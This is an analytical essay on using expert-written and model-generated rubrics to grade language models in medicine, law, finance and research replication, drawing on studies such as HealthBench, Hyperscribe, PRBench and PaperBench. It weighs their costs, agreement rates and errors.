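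A panel of graders may not solve this either. Rao and Callison-Burch compared language models with Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only probabilities, on HealthBench and eight other sets of human-graded texts. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models repeated its error 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent.

### Mistakes on single criteria

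An average can also hide how well graders do on difficult criteria. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 verdicts on whether a reply followed one instruction, such as a required format or topic. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a grader's accuracy on criteria that are met and on criteria that aren't, so guessing scores 50%. On the harder 1,452 verdicts, GPT-4.1 scored 63% and GPT-4o 56%.

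These figures don't mean that GPT-4.1 gets a third of HealthBench's criteria wrong, because the tasks are not medical and Pan and colleagues kept only criteria on which four models had disagreed. Models also set the correct answers. On the hard set, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 had to agree on each answer, which probably inflates o3's leading score of 85%. Two people checked a sample of 160 of the dataset's labels and agreed with 85% of them. The results do show that a grader with respectable overall accuracy can be close to chance on contested criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas call for the same kind of test for the cases where physicians disagree.

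*RubricEval* also supports HealthBench's grading method, in which the grader judges one criterion per request and gives an explanation before each verdict. On a mixed sample, GPT-4.1 reached 82% with this method, 70% when it judged the whole list at once with explanations, and 63% when it judged the whole list without them. The method also reduces the differences between graders but does not remove them. Three graders scored the same model's replies between 55% and 80% when judging the whole list without explanations, and between 62% and 74% when using HealthBench's method.

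### The same verdict for different reasons

Two judges can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined replies to patients that both a model and the clinicians' assessment had rated incomplete. The model identified the omission that concerned the clinician in only 24.6% of cases. Their concerns partly overlapped in 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For example, one reply gave advice on lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, but the model's criticism was that the reply did not list conditions that make exercise unsafe. Revising the reply to address that criticism would not have added the clinician's warning.

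The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. In the HealthBench part of the study, GPT-4.1 rather than a clinician checked the dataset's ideal answers against the clinicians' criteria, and DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of them. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three models being tested, then judged whether the reasons matched. In the other part, clinicians had marked the omissions in 540 replies on mental health and pregnancy. The models could hardly tell complete replies from incomplete ones there, with an AUC of 0.56 at best.

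The models in the comparison of reasons graded with general scales of completeness or model-written checklists, without a clinician's criteria for the question. The study is therefore better evidence about grading without expert criteria than about HealthBench's own grader, and it is a fairly good argument for having experts write the criteria. A criterion requiring a warning about falling weights would have pointed the model to the clinician's concern.

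The problem may persist in HealthBench when one criterion contains several requirements, because a physician and the grader can both answer "not met" with different requirements in mind. The verdicts OpenAI released are only "met" or "not met", so this would count as agreement.

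## What clinicians' rubrics cost: 823 patient encounters

Unlike the reports of HealthBench's launch, Shah and colleagues' paper gives the hours spent on its rubrics. Twenty clinicians wrote them over five months. The rubrics grade notes by Hyperscribe, a program from the medical-records company Canvas Medical that listens to a consultation and drafts entries for the patient's chart.

The test has 823 cases, mostly from primary care, psychiatry and oncology. Of these, 736 come from real consultations with 168 patients, and a language model generated the other 87 to cover situations missing from the recordings. The cases are short, with a median transcript of 419 words, and only 4.4% are classed as high acuity (clinically severe). The rubrics cover whether a note records the conversation faithfully, not whether the doctor made good decisions. The costs below are therefore probably near the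 low end for medicine.

### Writing a rubric and testing it

A clinician first read the transcript and the patient's history, then compared three to five notes that different versions of Hyperscribe had written for the case. After labelling the best and worst notes, the clinician wrote the criteria, starting from either a blank page or a partly filled "starter" rubric. A second clinician did the same independently. Every criterion begins with "Reward for" and has a positive point value, and the grader can award partial credit.

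Shah and colleagues then tested each rubric by having the grader score the best and worst notes three times each. They accepted the rubric only if the worst note's highest score was below the best note's lowest. Suppose the best note scores 88, 85 and 90, and the worst scores 60, 84 and 71. The rubric passes because 84 is less than 85. If the 84 had been an 86, the rubric would have failed, even though the best note's average would still be about 15 points higher.

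The test is a sensible check on wording because it shows whether a grader using the criteria reaches the same preference as the clinician who wrote them. But a good rubric can fail if the grader misreads it or if the notes are almost equally good. A companion paper, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), quotes a clinician who sometimes felt pushed to find "a distinction without a difference" to satisfy the scoring.

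The test also does not measure a rubric's coverage. If both notes leave out the patient's penicillin allergy, a rubric that has no item for the allergy can pass as easily as one that does.

### From 5,797 rubrics to 1,646

The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, of which 3,060 passed the test. The study used 1,646 of those, two for each case. The table shows the cost per rubric for each of these counts, based on the 919 hours that the clinicians logged and the $100 an hour that Shah and colleagues assume.

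| Stage | Rubrics | Minutes per rubric | Cost per rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | 5,797 | 9.5 | $16 |
| Passed the test | 3,060 | 18.0 | $30 |
| Used | 1,646 | 33.5 | $56 |

The published 17.7 minutes and $29.50 are slightly lower because they are based on 3,108 accepted rubrics. The study reports both 3,060 and 3,108 without explaining the difference. The companion paper says 2,469 of the 3,108 were used in the experiments, but 2,469 is the sum of the clinicians' 1,646 rubrics and 823 written by a model, which were never put through the test. The 3,108 may therefore include both kinds. Using 3,108 instead of 3,060 lowers the cost by only about 50 cents.

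Dividing the total cost by the number of rubrics used makes a much bigger difference. At $56 each, rubrics for 1,000 more cases would cost $56,000, not the $29,500 that the published rate implies. Shah and colleagues don't say why they left out 1,414 rubrics that had passed. Some may have been spare versions by the same clinician, but someone still had to pay for the time spent on them.

A second project might take less time, because the 919 hours include training and a side study in which clinicians guessed which cases were real. In a survey, the clinicians reported a median of 18 minutes per case, or about 494 hours for 1,646 rubrics. The remaining 425 hours presumably went to training, unused rubrics and slow cases, such as long psychiatric conversations. But practice may not save much time, since only half of the clinicians said they got faster.

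Writing the rubrics still took less time than clinicians would have needed to read every note. The seven versions of Hyperscribe produced 57,610 notes. Even at two minutes a note, reading them all once would have taken 1,920 hours, and the rubrics would have saved time by the fourth version. Testing another version costs about $3,600 in computing.

OpenAI's o3 wrote one rubric for each case for about $14 in total, or $0.02 per rubric. Shah and colleagues describe this as roughly 1,000 times cheaper than using clinicians, though at $56 per clinician-written rubric the ratio is closer to 3,000. The $0.02 doesn't include any checking. If a clinician spent five minutes reviewing each generated rubric, the cost would rise to about $8.35 per rubric, roughly a seventh of the cost of a clinician-written one.

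### Rankings before and after the notes improved

To test o3's cheap rubrics, Shah and colleagues ranked the ten notes for each case three times, once with each clinician's rubric and once with o3's. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau. The table shows the median tau for each version of Hyperscribe and the median score of its notes.

| Version | Median score | Clinician–clinician tau | Clinician–model tau |
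|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. Revised prompts | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. New data format | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Section-by-section processing | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Newer language models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the first four versions, the two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other better than with the model's. From version 5 on, the model's rubrics agreed with each clinician's at least as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other.

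Averaged over versions, clinician–clinician tau fell from 0.53 to 0.41, while clinician–model tau rose from 0.38 to 0.44. The drop in agreement between clinicians accounts for about two-thirds of the change in the gap between the two.

The rubrics were already written, so the fall does not mean that the clinicians' views had moved apart. Suppose one rubric scores three notes 60, 75 and 90, and another scores them 62, 70 and 93. Both rank the notes in the same order, so tau is 1. Better notes might score 94, 95 and 96 on the first rubric and 95, 94 and 97 on the second. The rubrics now differ by only one point on each note, but they rank the first two notes in opposite orders, so tau is 0.33.

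This happens when scores approach 100%. In versions 5 to 7, at least a quarter of the scores were perfect, and a rubric can't rank notes that all have full marks. Shah and colleagues don't explain how they counted such ties, and their choice could raise or lower tau.

They accept that the ceiling explains the fall, but argue that it can't explain the rise in clinician–model tau, which they attribute to better generated rubrics. That is hard to believe, because the companion paper lists 823 generated rubrics as a one-time cost, so apparently the same rubrics graded all seven versions and only the notes changed. The newer notes may have differed in ways that o3's criteria happened to pick up, such as obvious omissions. The rise is also small, and version 3 had already reached 0.44.

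### What similar rankings can hide

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that two rubrics can rank notes identically while checking different things. In the penicillin example, if all ten notes omit the allergy, a rubric that checks for it takes the same points off every note and leaves the ranking unchanged. That might not matter to a clinic choosing between versions of Hyperscribe, but a clinic deciding whether the notes are safe to use would need to know that the allergy is missing.

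The rubrics also shared two required criteria, one on completeness and one on not repeating the chart. Generated rubrics have four to six criteria, so these two make up between a third and a half of each. The shared criteria probably raise all the tau values, including those between clinicians. The starter rubrics could have raised agreement further if a model filled them in, because some of the clinicians' criteria may then have come from a model too. The study doesn't report what produced the starter rubrics or how many clinicians kept their wording.

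The study's evidence that clinicians' rubrics separate good notes from bad ones should also be read with caution. On the accepted rubrics, the best note scored a median of 83 points above the worst. But Shah and colleagues had rejected every rubric that failed to put the best note first, and the writers could see both notes when they chose the criteria. Even a rubric unrelated to quality would put two notes in the right order about half the time, so a few could have passed by luck after several attempts. Luck alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps, though, because a rubric needed only a one-point gap to pass. The ten new notes per case are a fairer test, and on those the two clinicians' rubrics reached a tau of at most 0.57.

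The generated rubrics did not have to pass the test. In one way this makes their results more impressive, because the study compared unscreened generated rubrics with the better half of the clinicians'. It also means nobody knows how many of the 823 would have scored the note a clinician judged worst above the one judged best. Finding out would have taken fewer than 10,000 gradings, since each case already had two clinicians' choices of best and worst. This seems a strange omission in a study that recommends using generated rubrics for routine tests.

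Canvas Medical paid for the clinicians' work and employs or contracts four of the nine authors. The other five helped write the rubrics. The company gains if Hyperscribe's scores rise and if cheap rubrics prove good enough to test it. To their credit, Shah and colleagues say that the rise from 84% to 95% coincided with newer models from outside suppliers, and they planned to release the cases and rubrics publicly, which would let other researchers run the missing test.

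### What specialists earn for this work

Shah and colleagues assumed $100 an hour and did not report what the clinicians earned. The assumption is reasonably consistent with market rates. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reported in November that platforms were recruiting specialized professionals at $100 an hour or more. Most published rates cover AI training work in general, which includes writing questions, correcting answers and writing rubrics.

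DataAnnotation, a company that sells such work, offers clinicians a starting rate of $50 an hour. Mercor, a large San Francisco recruiter of experts for AI companies, pays doctors $110 to $250 an hour, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* cites a Mercor listing that offered up to $350 an hour to psychiatry experts who would design clinical scenarios and evaluate a model's answers. At these rates, the same 919 hours would have cost the following.

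| Hourly rate | Cost per rubric used | Total for 919 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $28 | $46,000 |
| $110 | $61 | $101,000 |
| $250 | $140 | $230,000 |
| $350 | $195 | $322,000 |

An AI company that hires experts through a recruiter pays more than this. Dagens PS reports that the recruiter Mercor has gross revenue of $2 billion a year and pays experts over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year. If the two figures cover roughly the same period, Mercor's clients pay about $137 for every $100 that reaches an expert.

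Lawyers' advertised pay varies even more widely. Dagens PS gives $60 to $150 an hour at Mercor, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing a Bloomberg report, reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys up to $400. The top of an advertised range may apply to very few people. Dagens PS also reports that AI trainers, including those without professional qualifications, earn an average of $31 an hour.

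### Money, delay or a shortage of experts

The companion paper takes the 1,000-fold difference in cost as confirmation that expert availability is "the primary constraint on evaluation coverage." The difference does not show that experts are scarce, because clinicians would cost far more than a language model even if thousands of them were looking for rubric work.

The 20 clinicians worked a total of 919 hours over five months, or about two hours a week each. If all of them had worked full-time, they would have finished in a little over a week. The work took five months because each clinician spent so few hours a week on it, and the study doesn't report whether they had no more time or Canvas Medical asked for no more.

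Other reporting suggests that such work often has to fit around another job. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Melania Poonacha, a San Francisco doctor who works 50 to 60 hours a week on a hospital's night shift and about ten more for Mercor on her days off. Twenty clinicians working ten hours a week could have finished the rubrics in under five weeks. Higher pay might persuade some doctors to do more, but Poonacha has little free time left.

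Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, has said that AI companies want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply, according to Dagens PS. He has an interest in making experts sound scarce. Foody (2026) wrote in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* in November 2026 that his network had more than five million experts "getting paid" to train models. Pay of $4 million a day would come to 80 cents each for five million people, so most of them can't be doing much work.

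Mercor's payments give a better idea of supply. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor paid an average of $86 an hour and about $2 million a day in total, which is roughly 23,000 hours of work a day. The later figures in Dagens PS, $111 an hour and over $4 million a day, give about 36,000 hours. Average pay rose by 29% and hours by about 55%. The mix of jobs may have changed, but it seems AI companies could get many more expert hours by paying moderately more.

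Money is not the main obstacle to a test of this size for a large AI company. At 33.5 minutes each, even 5,000 rubrics would take about 2,800 hours. At $250 an hour, that would cost $700,000, less than a fifth of what Mercor pays out in a day. But $92,000 for 823 short cases could well be too expensive for a hospital or a university group.

A shortage is more likely in narrow specialties. Mercor's 36,000 hours a day include work by screenwriters and chess players, who can't write a rubric for an oncology visit. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports rates of up to $250 an hour for dermatologists and up to $45 for video editors. Paying for experts' time doesn't guarantee expert judgement. Mint also reports that Mercor makes contractors install time-tracking software, partly to stop them using AI to critique AI, and has caught some doing so.

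Each useful task or rubric may also take experts longer to write as models improve. The Information spoke to a linguistics expert who could once think of three or four tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 failed, but only one or two that GPT-5 failed. At the same hourly rate, each task had become about twice as expensive. He is one person in another field, and he was writing tasks rather than rubrics, but Shah and colleagues' clinicians had a similar difficulty when the best and worst notes were nearly alike.

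## Rubrics for law and finance: PRBench and analysts' criteria

Rubric criteria are easier to check in law and finance than in medicine, because many of the questions have an answer that someone can look up in a statute or calculate from a company's accounts. Such checks have revealed wrong figures in rubrics that experts wrote.

### Building PRBench

Scale AI published *PRBench* in November 2025. Its 182 contributors were lawyers with a JD (the US professional law degree) or a foreign equivalent, and finance professionals with either a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts, or at least six years' experience. Akyürek and colleagues asked them for questions that they or their clients would want answered, and discouraged exam-style questions. The contributors wrote 600 finance tasks with 10,264 criteria and 500 law tasks with 9,092, an average of about six tasks and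 106 criteria per contributor. In about 30% of the tasks, the expert built up the facts over several turns of conversation with an open-source model.

Lawyers used the extremes of the −10 to +10 point scale more often than finance professionals did. A second expert edited each task and sent comments to its author. Software checked the criteria against the writing rules, and reviewers read a random sample.

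Akyürek and colleagues tested twenty models on PRBench. The best scores were 51% in finance and 50% in law. On the Hard subset, the half of the tasks with the lowest average scores, the best scores were 39% in finance and 37% in law, achieved by GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro. They also ran five models on the Hard subset once with web search and once without.

| Model | Finance | Finance, with search | Law | Law, with search |
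|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.4% | 38.2% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| o3 | 33.6% | 34.7% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.3% | 29.0% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31.4% | 33.3% | 32.5% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.6% | 20.7% | 29.7% | 25.5% |

Search lowered Claude's and Gemini's scores, apparently because they relied on the search results and gave less coherent answers. The scores come from single runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Gaps on some subjects were much larger. On criteria about corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 64% and Grok 4 scored 16%.

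### A wiretapping charge in New Hampshire

In one legal task, a lawyer's client used his phone to film a police officer searching his house without a warrant. The officer arrested him in the driveway, and because the video has sound, he now faces a felony wiretapping charge. The lawyer asks for the best strategy before trial. These are some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 federal appeals decision, as the prevailing law | +10 |
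| States that people may record police on duty in public, within reasonable limits | +10 |
| Argues for dismissal if the indictment doesn't allege a knowing state of mind | +9 |
| Notes that New Hampshire's wiretapping statute differs from that of Massachusetts | +5 |
| Suggests putting the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion | +3 |
| Mentions pretrial motions or defences such as suppression of evidence or a speedy trial | −8 to −10 |

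A grader with no legal training could apply most of these criteria, which is the main benefit of having a lawyer write them. But a grader who took the last one literally could take off points for advice that other criteria reward, because a motion to dismiss is a pretrial motion. The author presumably wanted to penalise a stock list of defences that don't fit the case.

Some of the rubric's criteria also overlap, although *PRBench*'s rules forbid this. Four of them reward versions of the point that the officer could not expect his words to stay private. Three are worth 8 points each and the fourth is worth 8 to 10, so an answer that overlooks this argument loses at least 32 points, compared with 10 for missing the leading case.

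### What the 93.9% agreement measures

At the end of the project, experts who had not written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a short reason. Their instructions were to agree if the criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, and they agreed 93.9% of the time. The average rubric has 17.6 criteria, so reviewers rejected about one per task. If the rejections were spread randomly, about a third of rubrics with 17 criteria would have none. Akyürek and colleagues don't report whether they removed the rejected criteria.

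The reviewers judged a finished list one item at a time, so 93.9% doesn't measure how often two experts agree on what a good answer contains. If the New Hampshire lawyer had forgotten the right to record police, a reviewer could have accepted everything else, and the percentage would have been no lower. The privacy criteria could all pass as well, since each is reasonable on its own. The reviewers also weren't asked how many points each criterion should be worth.

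Accepting a sensible criterion is also much easier than thinking of it. Testing whether two lawyers would write the same list requires giving them the same question separately, and the paper reports no such test by Scale AI. When Shah and colleagues did this with clinicians, the resulting pairs of rubrics produced only moderately similar rankings of notes.

Experts also agree less when they apply the criteria than when they approve them. Two experts graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 101 tasks, and the kappa between them was 0.589. OpenAI's o4-mini had an average kappa of 0.603 with the same experts, and Akyürek and colleagues chose it as the grader because it was cheap.

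### Analysts choose between expert and generated rubrics

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects experts' input once and reuses it for new questions. Experts write general principles, for example that a figure must belong to the right company and period. Models turn these into 1,224 reusable criteria for 200 kinds of task, and experts screen the criteria. For each new question, GPT-5.6 Sol looks up or calculates the values that a correct answer needs, and Claude Opus 5 then reopens the sources and repeats the calculations. Software rejects any rubric that breaks set rules, for example by giving 50 or fewer of its 100 points to what the question asked for. A human steps in only when a run fails.

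Three in-house analysts then compared these generated rubrics with experts' rubrics for 45 questions from three public finance tests. They saw each pair without labels and chose the rubric they would rather grade with.

| Source of the questions | Preferred generated | Tie | Preferred expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| FrontierFinance | 42 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | 33 | 2 | 10 |
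| Total | 107 | 7 | 21 |

The analysts preferred the generated rubric in 79% of their 135 choices. Each analyst rated the experts' rubrics below 3 on average, on a scale from 1 (would not use) to 5 (would use without changes).

The comparison has weaknesses. The "in-house" analysts presumably work for LinqAlpha, the company behind the system. The labels were hidden, but only generated rubrics have point values such as 1.7, so anyone who had seen the system's output before might have recognised it. I would still be surprised if this explained a result of 107 to 21, particularly since the analysts gave detailed reasons.

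 The reasons also point to real differences between the rubrics.

### Opposite reasons for the same choice

Analyst A liked rubrics that "stayed close to what the question actually asked" and put most of the points on the final answer. For one FrontierFinance question about Tesla's revenue breakdown in the most recent quarter, seven of the expert's 16 criteria concern the full year instead. Analyst B objected to flat lists of steps, under which a half-finished answer about Duolingo's market size could still earn half the points. Analyst C wanted credit for every step, so that a grader can see where a calculation went wrong and one mistake doesn't lose all the points.

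The objections to the generated rubrics conflict in the same way. For a question about a leveraged buyout of the software firm EPAM, the expert wrote five criteria and the system wrote 20. Analyst A thought the 20 gave too much weight to inputs and intermediate calculations. On a question comparing the growth of two security companies, an answer that gave only the starting revenues would earn 12.4 points under the generated rubric and none under the expert's. Analyst C, by contrast, thought the generated rubrics for six BigFinanceBench questions scored too few steps.

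Other complaints were less about taste. One generated rubric gave half its points for the name and start date of a new chief executive, although most of the question was about the share price. Another allowed a 1% margin of error, wide enough to accept an answer calculated with the wrong number of days in the fiscal year.

Lee and colleagues suggest that each institution can set the level of detail in its own guidance. That is reasonable for a bank testing its own tools, but a public test has to use one level for everyone, and some competent analysts will dislike that level.

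### Wrong figures in experts' rubrics

Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained an error that Lee and colleagues count:

- The Shake Shack rubric carried changes in opening costs and head-office expenses into restaurant-level profit, a measure that excludes both.
- The Intel rubric stated that revenue fell in two divisions in 2024, when it rose in both.
- The Tesla rubric gave a figure for fourth-quarter car sales that doesn't fit its own subtotal. Analyst A identified it as the third-quarter figure.

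A fourth rubric among the 45, on the shopping-channel company QVC, contradicts itself. It calculates twelve months of adjusted operating profit as $888 million, but then requires debt to be divided by $880 million. That division gives 7.52, but the rubric's expected answer is 7.45, which is correct for $888 million. A strict grader would fail a correct answer on two criteria worth 4 of the 36 points, limiting its score to 89%.

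Four in 45 is about 9%, which is probably a minimum because Lee and colleagues did not report a full audit. They also did not count errors in the generated rubrics, so we can't tell from the study which kind is more accurate. One generated rubric misread a question about Chipotle, applying a hypothetical increase in new store openings to all stores. An answer with the same misreading scored 55 points, while the original answer scored zero.

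These errors complicate the usual way of testing generated rubrics, which is to measure how much of an expert's rubric they reproduce. The system matched 81% of expert criteria, including the expected value, on Finance Agent Benchmark, 61% on BigFinanceBench and 41% on FrontierFinance. But the analysts preferred the generated rubrics almost every time on FrontierFinance. A low match can mean that the system missed something important, or that it left out criteria for things nobody had asked for.

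### Keeping only the criteria that models agree on

*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) uses experts only to check the graders. The researchers took 104 questions from users of a Chinese financial research service, collected reports on each from ten AI products, and had models write 14,450 criteria based on those reports.

Three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, and three models then judged the same sample of 4,052 items, each item being one report paired with one criterion. The mean kappa was 0.622 between pairs of analysts, compared with 0.694 between a model and an analyst. The paper's headline figure of 98.67% agreement covers only the 2,867 items on which the analysts all agreed with each other and the models did too. Across all items, the majority judgment of the analysts matched that of the models 90.4% of the time.

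Luan and colleagues then applied two filters to the full set. The first kept only the 3,687 criteria on which all three models gave the same verdict as each other for each of the ten reports. The second removed criteria that every report met or every report failed, which left 2,600, or 18% of the original number.

The first filter removes a criterion if the models split on any of the ten reports, which discards some criteria that experts find clear. The models split on 616 items in the sample, and the three analysts were unanimous on 245 of those. The filter would remove even more criteria with human judges, who were unanimous on 77% of items, compared with 85% for the models. If disagreements were spread evenly, three analysts would agree on all ten reports for only about 7% of criteria.

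Criteria that call for judgement are probably the most likely to be removed. When one model graded the same reports three times, its verdicts changed on 10% of criteria about insight and 7% of those about following instructions. Luan and colleagues don't report how many of each kind they kept. If they removed most of the insight criteria, the final test would favour reports that include the expected items over reports that reason well about them.

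The second filter did not change the ranking of the ten products. Every report met 1,056 of the 1,087 criteria it removed, though some of those could still matter if a later product fails them. Every report failed the other 31, some of which may be important. The models drew their criteria from the products' own reports, so they could easily have left out other important points that every report missed.

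Neither filter checks whether a criterion is true. If a criterion required the wrong Tesla sales figure, three models could still agree perfectly on which reports contained it. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their "gold" criteria are reproducible and informative, but that they haven't proven each one correct.

### Calculation, convention and jurisdiction

An outsider can prove a finance criterion wrong with the company's annual report and a calculator, as with QVC. It is harder to prove that a doctor's criterion on when to call for help deserves 10 points. Lawyers and analysts also seem to agree somewhat more than physicians when they apply criteria, with kappas of 0.589 and 0.622, compared with about 0.36 on HealthBench's shared criteria and 0.51 on the task-specific criteria in the Japanese study. The samples and criteria differ too much to attribute the gap to the subject alone.

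The correct answer to a calculation can depend on a convention. One BigFinanceBench question asks what share of Texas Roadhouse's capital spending went to its Bubba's 33 restaurants, as a simple average over five quarters. Averaging the five quarterly percentages gives 11.8%, while dividing capital spending on Bubba's 33 over the whole period by the company's total capital spending gives 11.4%. The phrase "simple average" suggests the first method, and the generated rubric accepts only 11.8%. When a question leaves the choice open, a rubric writer who overlooks one convention will cause competent answers to be marked wrong. Lee and colleagues' system can accept a value for each convention in such cases, as long as the answer doesn't mix them.

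Many finance questions have no single number to calculate. One *PRBench* task is to recommend early warnings that would alert a bank before its liquidity falls below the legal minimum. The rubric gives 10 points for any three numerical triggers and lists examples, so the grader must decide whether an unlisted trigger is sensible.

The answer to a legal question often depends on the jurisdiction. The New Hampshire rubric would be wrong in a state where one party's consent is enough to record a conversation. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged authors to indicate the jurisdiction, partly to make the rubrics less subjective. HealthBench's physicians disagreed more when this kind of fact was missing.

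A legal rubric is hard to reuse in another jurisdiction. *PRBench*'s 1,100 tasks span 114 countries and dependencies, an average of fewer than ten each, so it provides little evidence of how well a model knows the law in most of them. A medical criterion on recognising a stroke needs far less rewriting for use in another country, although drug availability and local guidelines vary.

Test-makers can also avoid disagreement by leaving out the questions that cause it. *Xpertbench* (2026), a test from ByteDance with 244 finance and 215 law tasks, kept only questions with clearly definable criteria and excluded those that relied on subjective preference. This makes grading more reliable, but it probably removes many of the questions on which good lawyers would disagree about what to advise a client.

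## Rubrics for long research tasks: PaperBench and ResearchRubrics

*PRBench* grades each answer on about 17 criteria. Rubrics for a codebase or a long report are usually longer, and sometimes only a few people know the work well enough to write them.

### A paper as a tree of requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests how well AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The papers come from ICML 2024, a leading conference in the field. An agent is a language model that can run code and browse the web by itself. For each paper, the agent had up to 12 hours and received the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but not the rubric or the authors' code. It had to write its own code and a script to run all the experiments. The testers then ran that script on a clean machine, so an agent couldn't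 earn credit for results it had typed in.

Each rubric is a tree. The top requirement is to reproduce the paper's core contributions. The next level lists those contributions, and each level below breaks the requirements above it into smaller ones. The leaves are pass-or-fail criteria that an expert familiar with the paper could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, of three kinds.

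| Kind of leaf | Number | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | 3,674 | Source code that seems to implement a step correctly |
| Execution | 4,076 | Evidence that a step actually ran |
| Result match | 566 | Output that agrees with a finding in the paper |

Replicating a paper means matching its results, so a rubric could consist only of result leaves. Starace and colleagues added the other two kinds of leaf to give credit for partial progress. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) applies a similar design to other sciences, with leaves for modelling, execution and validation.

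### One branch, scored

The grader marks only the leaves. Each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, up to the top of the tree. An item's weight reflects its importance relative to the others under the same parent, regardless of difficulty. Here is an invented branch for a paper on a new way to train image classifiers.

| Requirement | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Implement the method** | 3 | 2/3 |
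| Error formula matches the paper's equation | 2 | pass |
| Learning rate follows the paper's schedule | 1 | fail |
| **Run the experiments** | 1 | 1/2 |
| Training completes on the first image set | 1 | pass |
| Training completes on the second image set | 1 | fail |
| **Match the results** | 2 | 0 |
| New method beats the old one on both sets | 1 | fail |

The branch's score is (3 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 0) ÷ 6, or 42%. The leaf for the error formula is worth 3/6 × 2/3, or a third of the branch, and each training leaf is worth 1/6 × 1/2, or a twelfth.

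If the paper had used 20 image sets instead of two, 20 of the 23 criteria in a flat list with equal points would concern running the experiments. In the tree, running the experiments would still be worth a sixth of the branch. A tree would also have helped with the wiretapping rubric in *PRBench*, where four overlapping criteria gave one argument about three times the points of the leading case. The author could have put all four under one parent and weighted the argument once. But the weights near the top of a tree matter a lot, because a single one can count for more than hundreds of leaves.

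The number of leaves per paper ranges from 69 to 1,963, with a median of 192, and five papers account for 65% of the 8,316 leaves. The longest rubric is for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations. Of its 1,963 leaves, 1,815 check that something ran, and most of these probably repeat the same check for different settings. The writers therefore made fewer separate decisions than the total suggests. The uneven counts don't distort the final score, which gives each paper equal weight.

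### Why there are only 20 papers

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and colleagues reviewed it over several rounds. One of the paper's original authors then checked it under a formal agreement, often over several more rounds. The author also clarified points that the paper left unclear, and the engineers wrote down these clarifications for the agents. Some papers needed extra notes that only the grader saw.

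Starace and colleagues say each rubric took "many tens of hours" on average, spread over several weeks. If the average was 50 hours, the 20 rubrics took 1,000 hours in total, or about seven minutes per leaf. At $100 an hour, one rubric would cost $5,000, roughly 90 times as much as a clinician's rubric for a short consultation.

OpenAI can afford that, but it can't hire more authors of a given paper. It approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. It also had trouble training other people to write rubrics of the quality it wanted.

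The need for a willing author also affected which papers were in the test. OpenAI excluded a paper if at least three-quarters of its authors had affiliations, such as with certain companies or countries, that made cooperation unlikely. For practical reasons, it also excluded papers that required several linked machines, closed models such as GPT-4, or data collected from people. Much of the work at the largest AI companies would fail at least one of these filters, so a score on *PaperBench* is little evidence of whether an agent could reproduce that work.

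An author knows details that the paper leaves out, but may not be the best judge of which findings matter most. A rival who doubts the main claim would probably put more weight on the comparison with older methods. Starace and colleagues accept that many other versions of their rubrics would be "no less valid".

### Checking the grader

Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so OpenAI used a model to grade instead. The model gets one leaf of the rubric at a time, along with the paper and the files from the attempt that seem most relevant. To test the model, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand, leaf by leaf, and treated those grades as correct.

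| Grader | F1 | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

They chose o3-mini. For comparison, they estimate that an expert would cost $1,200, based on 12 hours at $100 an hour.

The o3-mini grader was right about 83% of the time, so it would get some 70 leaves wrong in a rubric of average length. This was probably less of a problem for the agents of 2025 than it sounds. If the grader had wrongly passed one in six of the leaves that an attempt failed, even a nearly worthless attempt would have scored about 17%. The weakest agent averaged 2.6%, so the grader can't have been that lenient with bad work. It may make more mistakes on better attempts, where more of the code is nearly right. The grader was also tested on only five papers, too few to show which kinds of research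 it grades badly, and some of the test attempts were modified versions of the authors' own code, which may not resemble what agents write.

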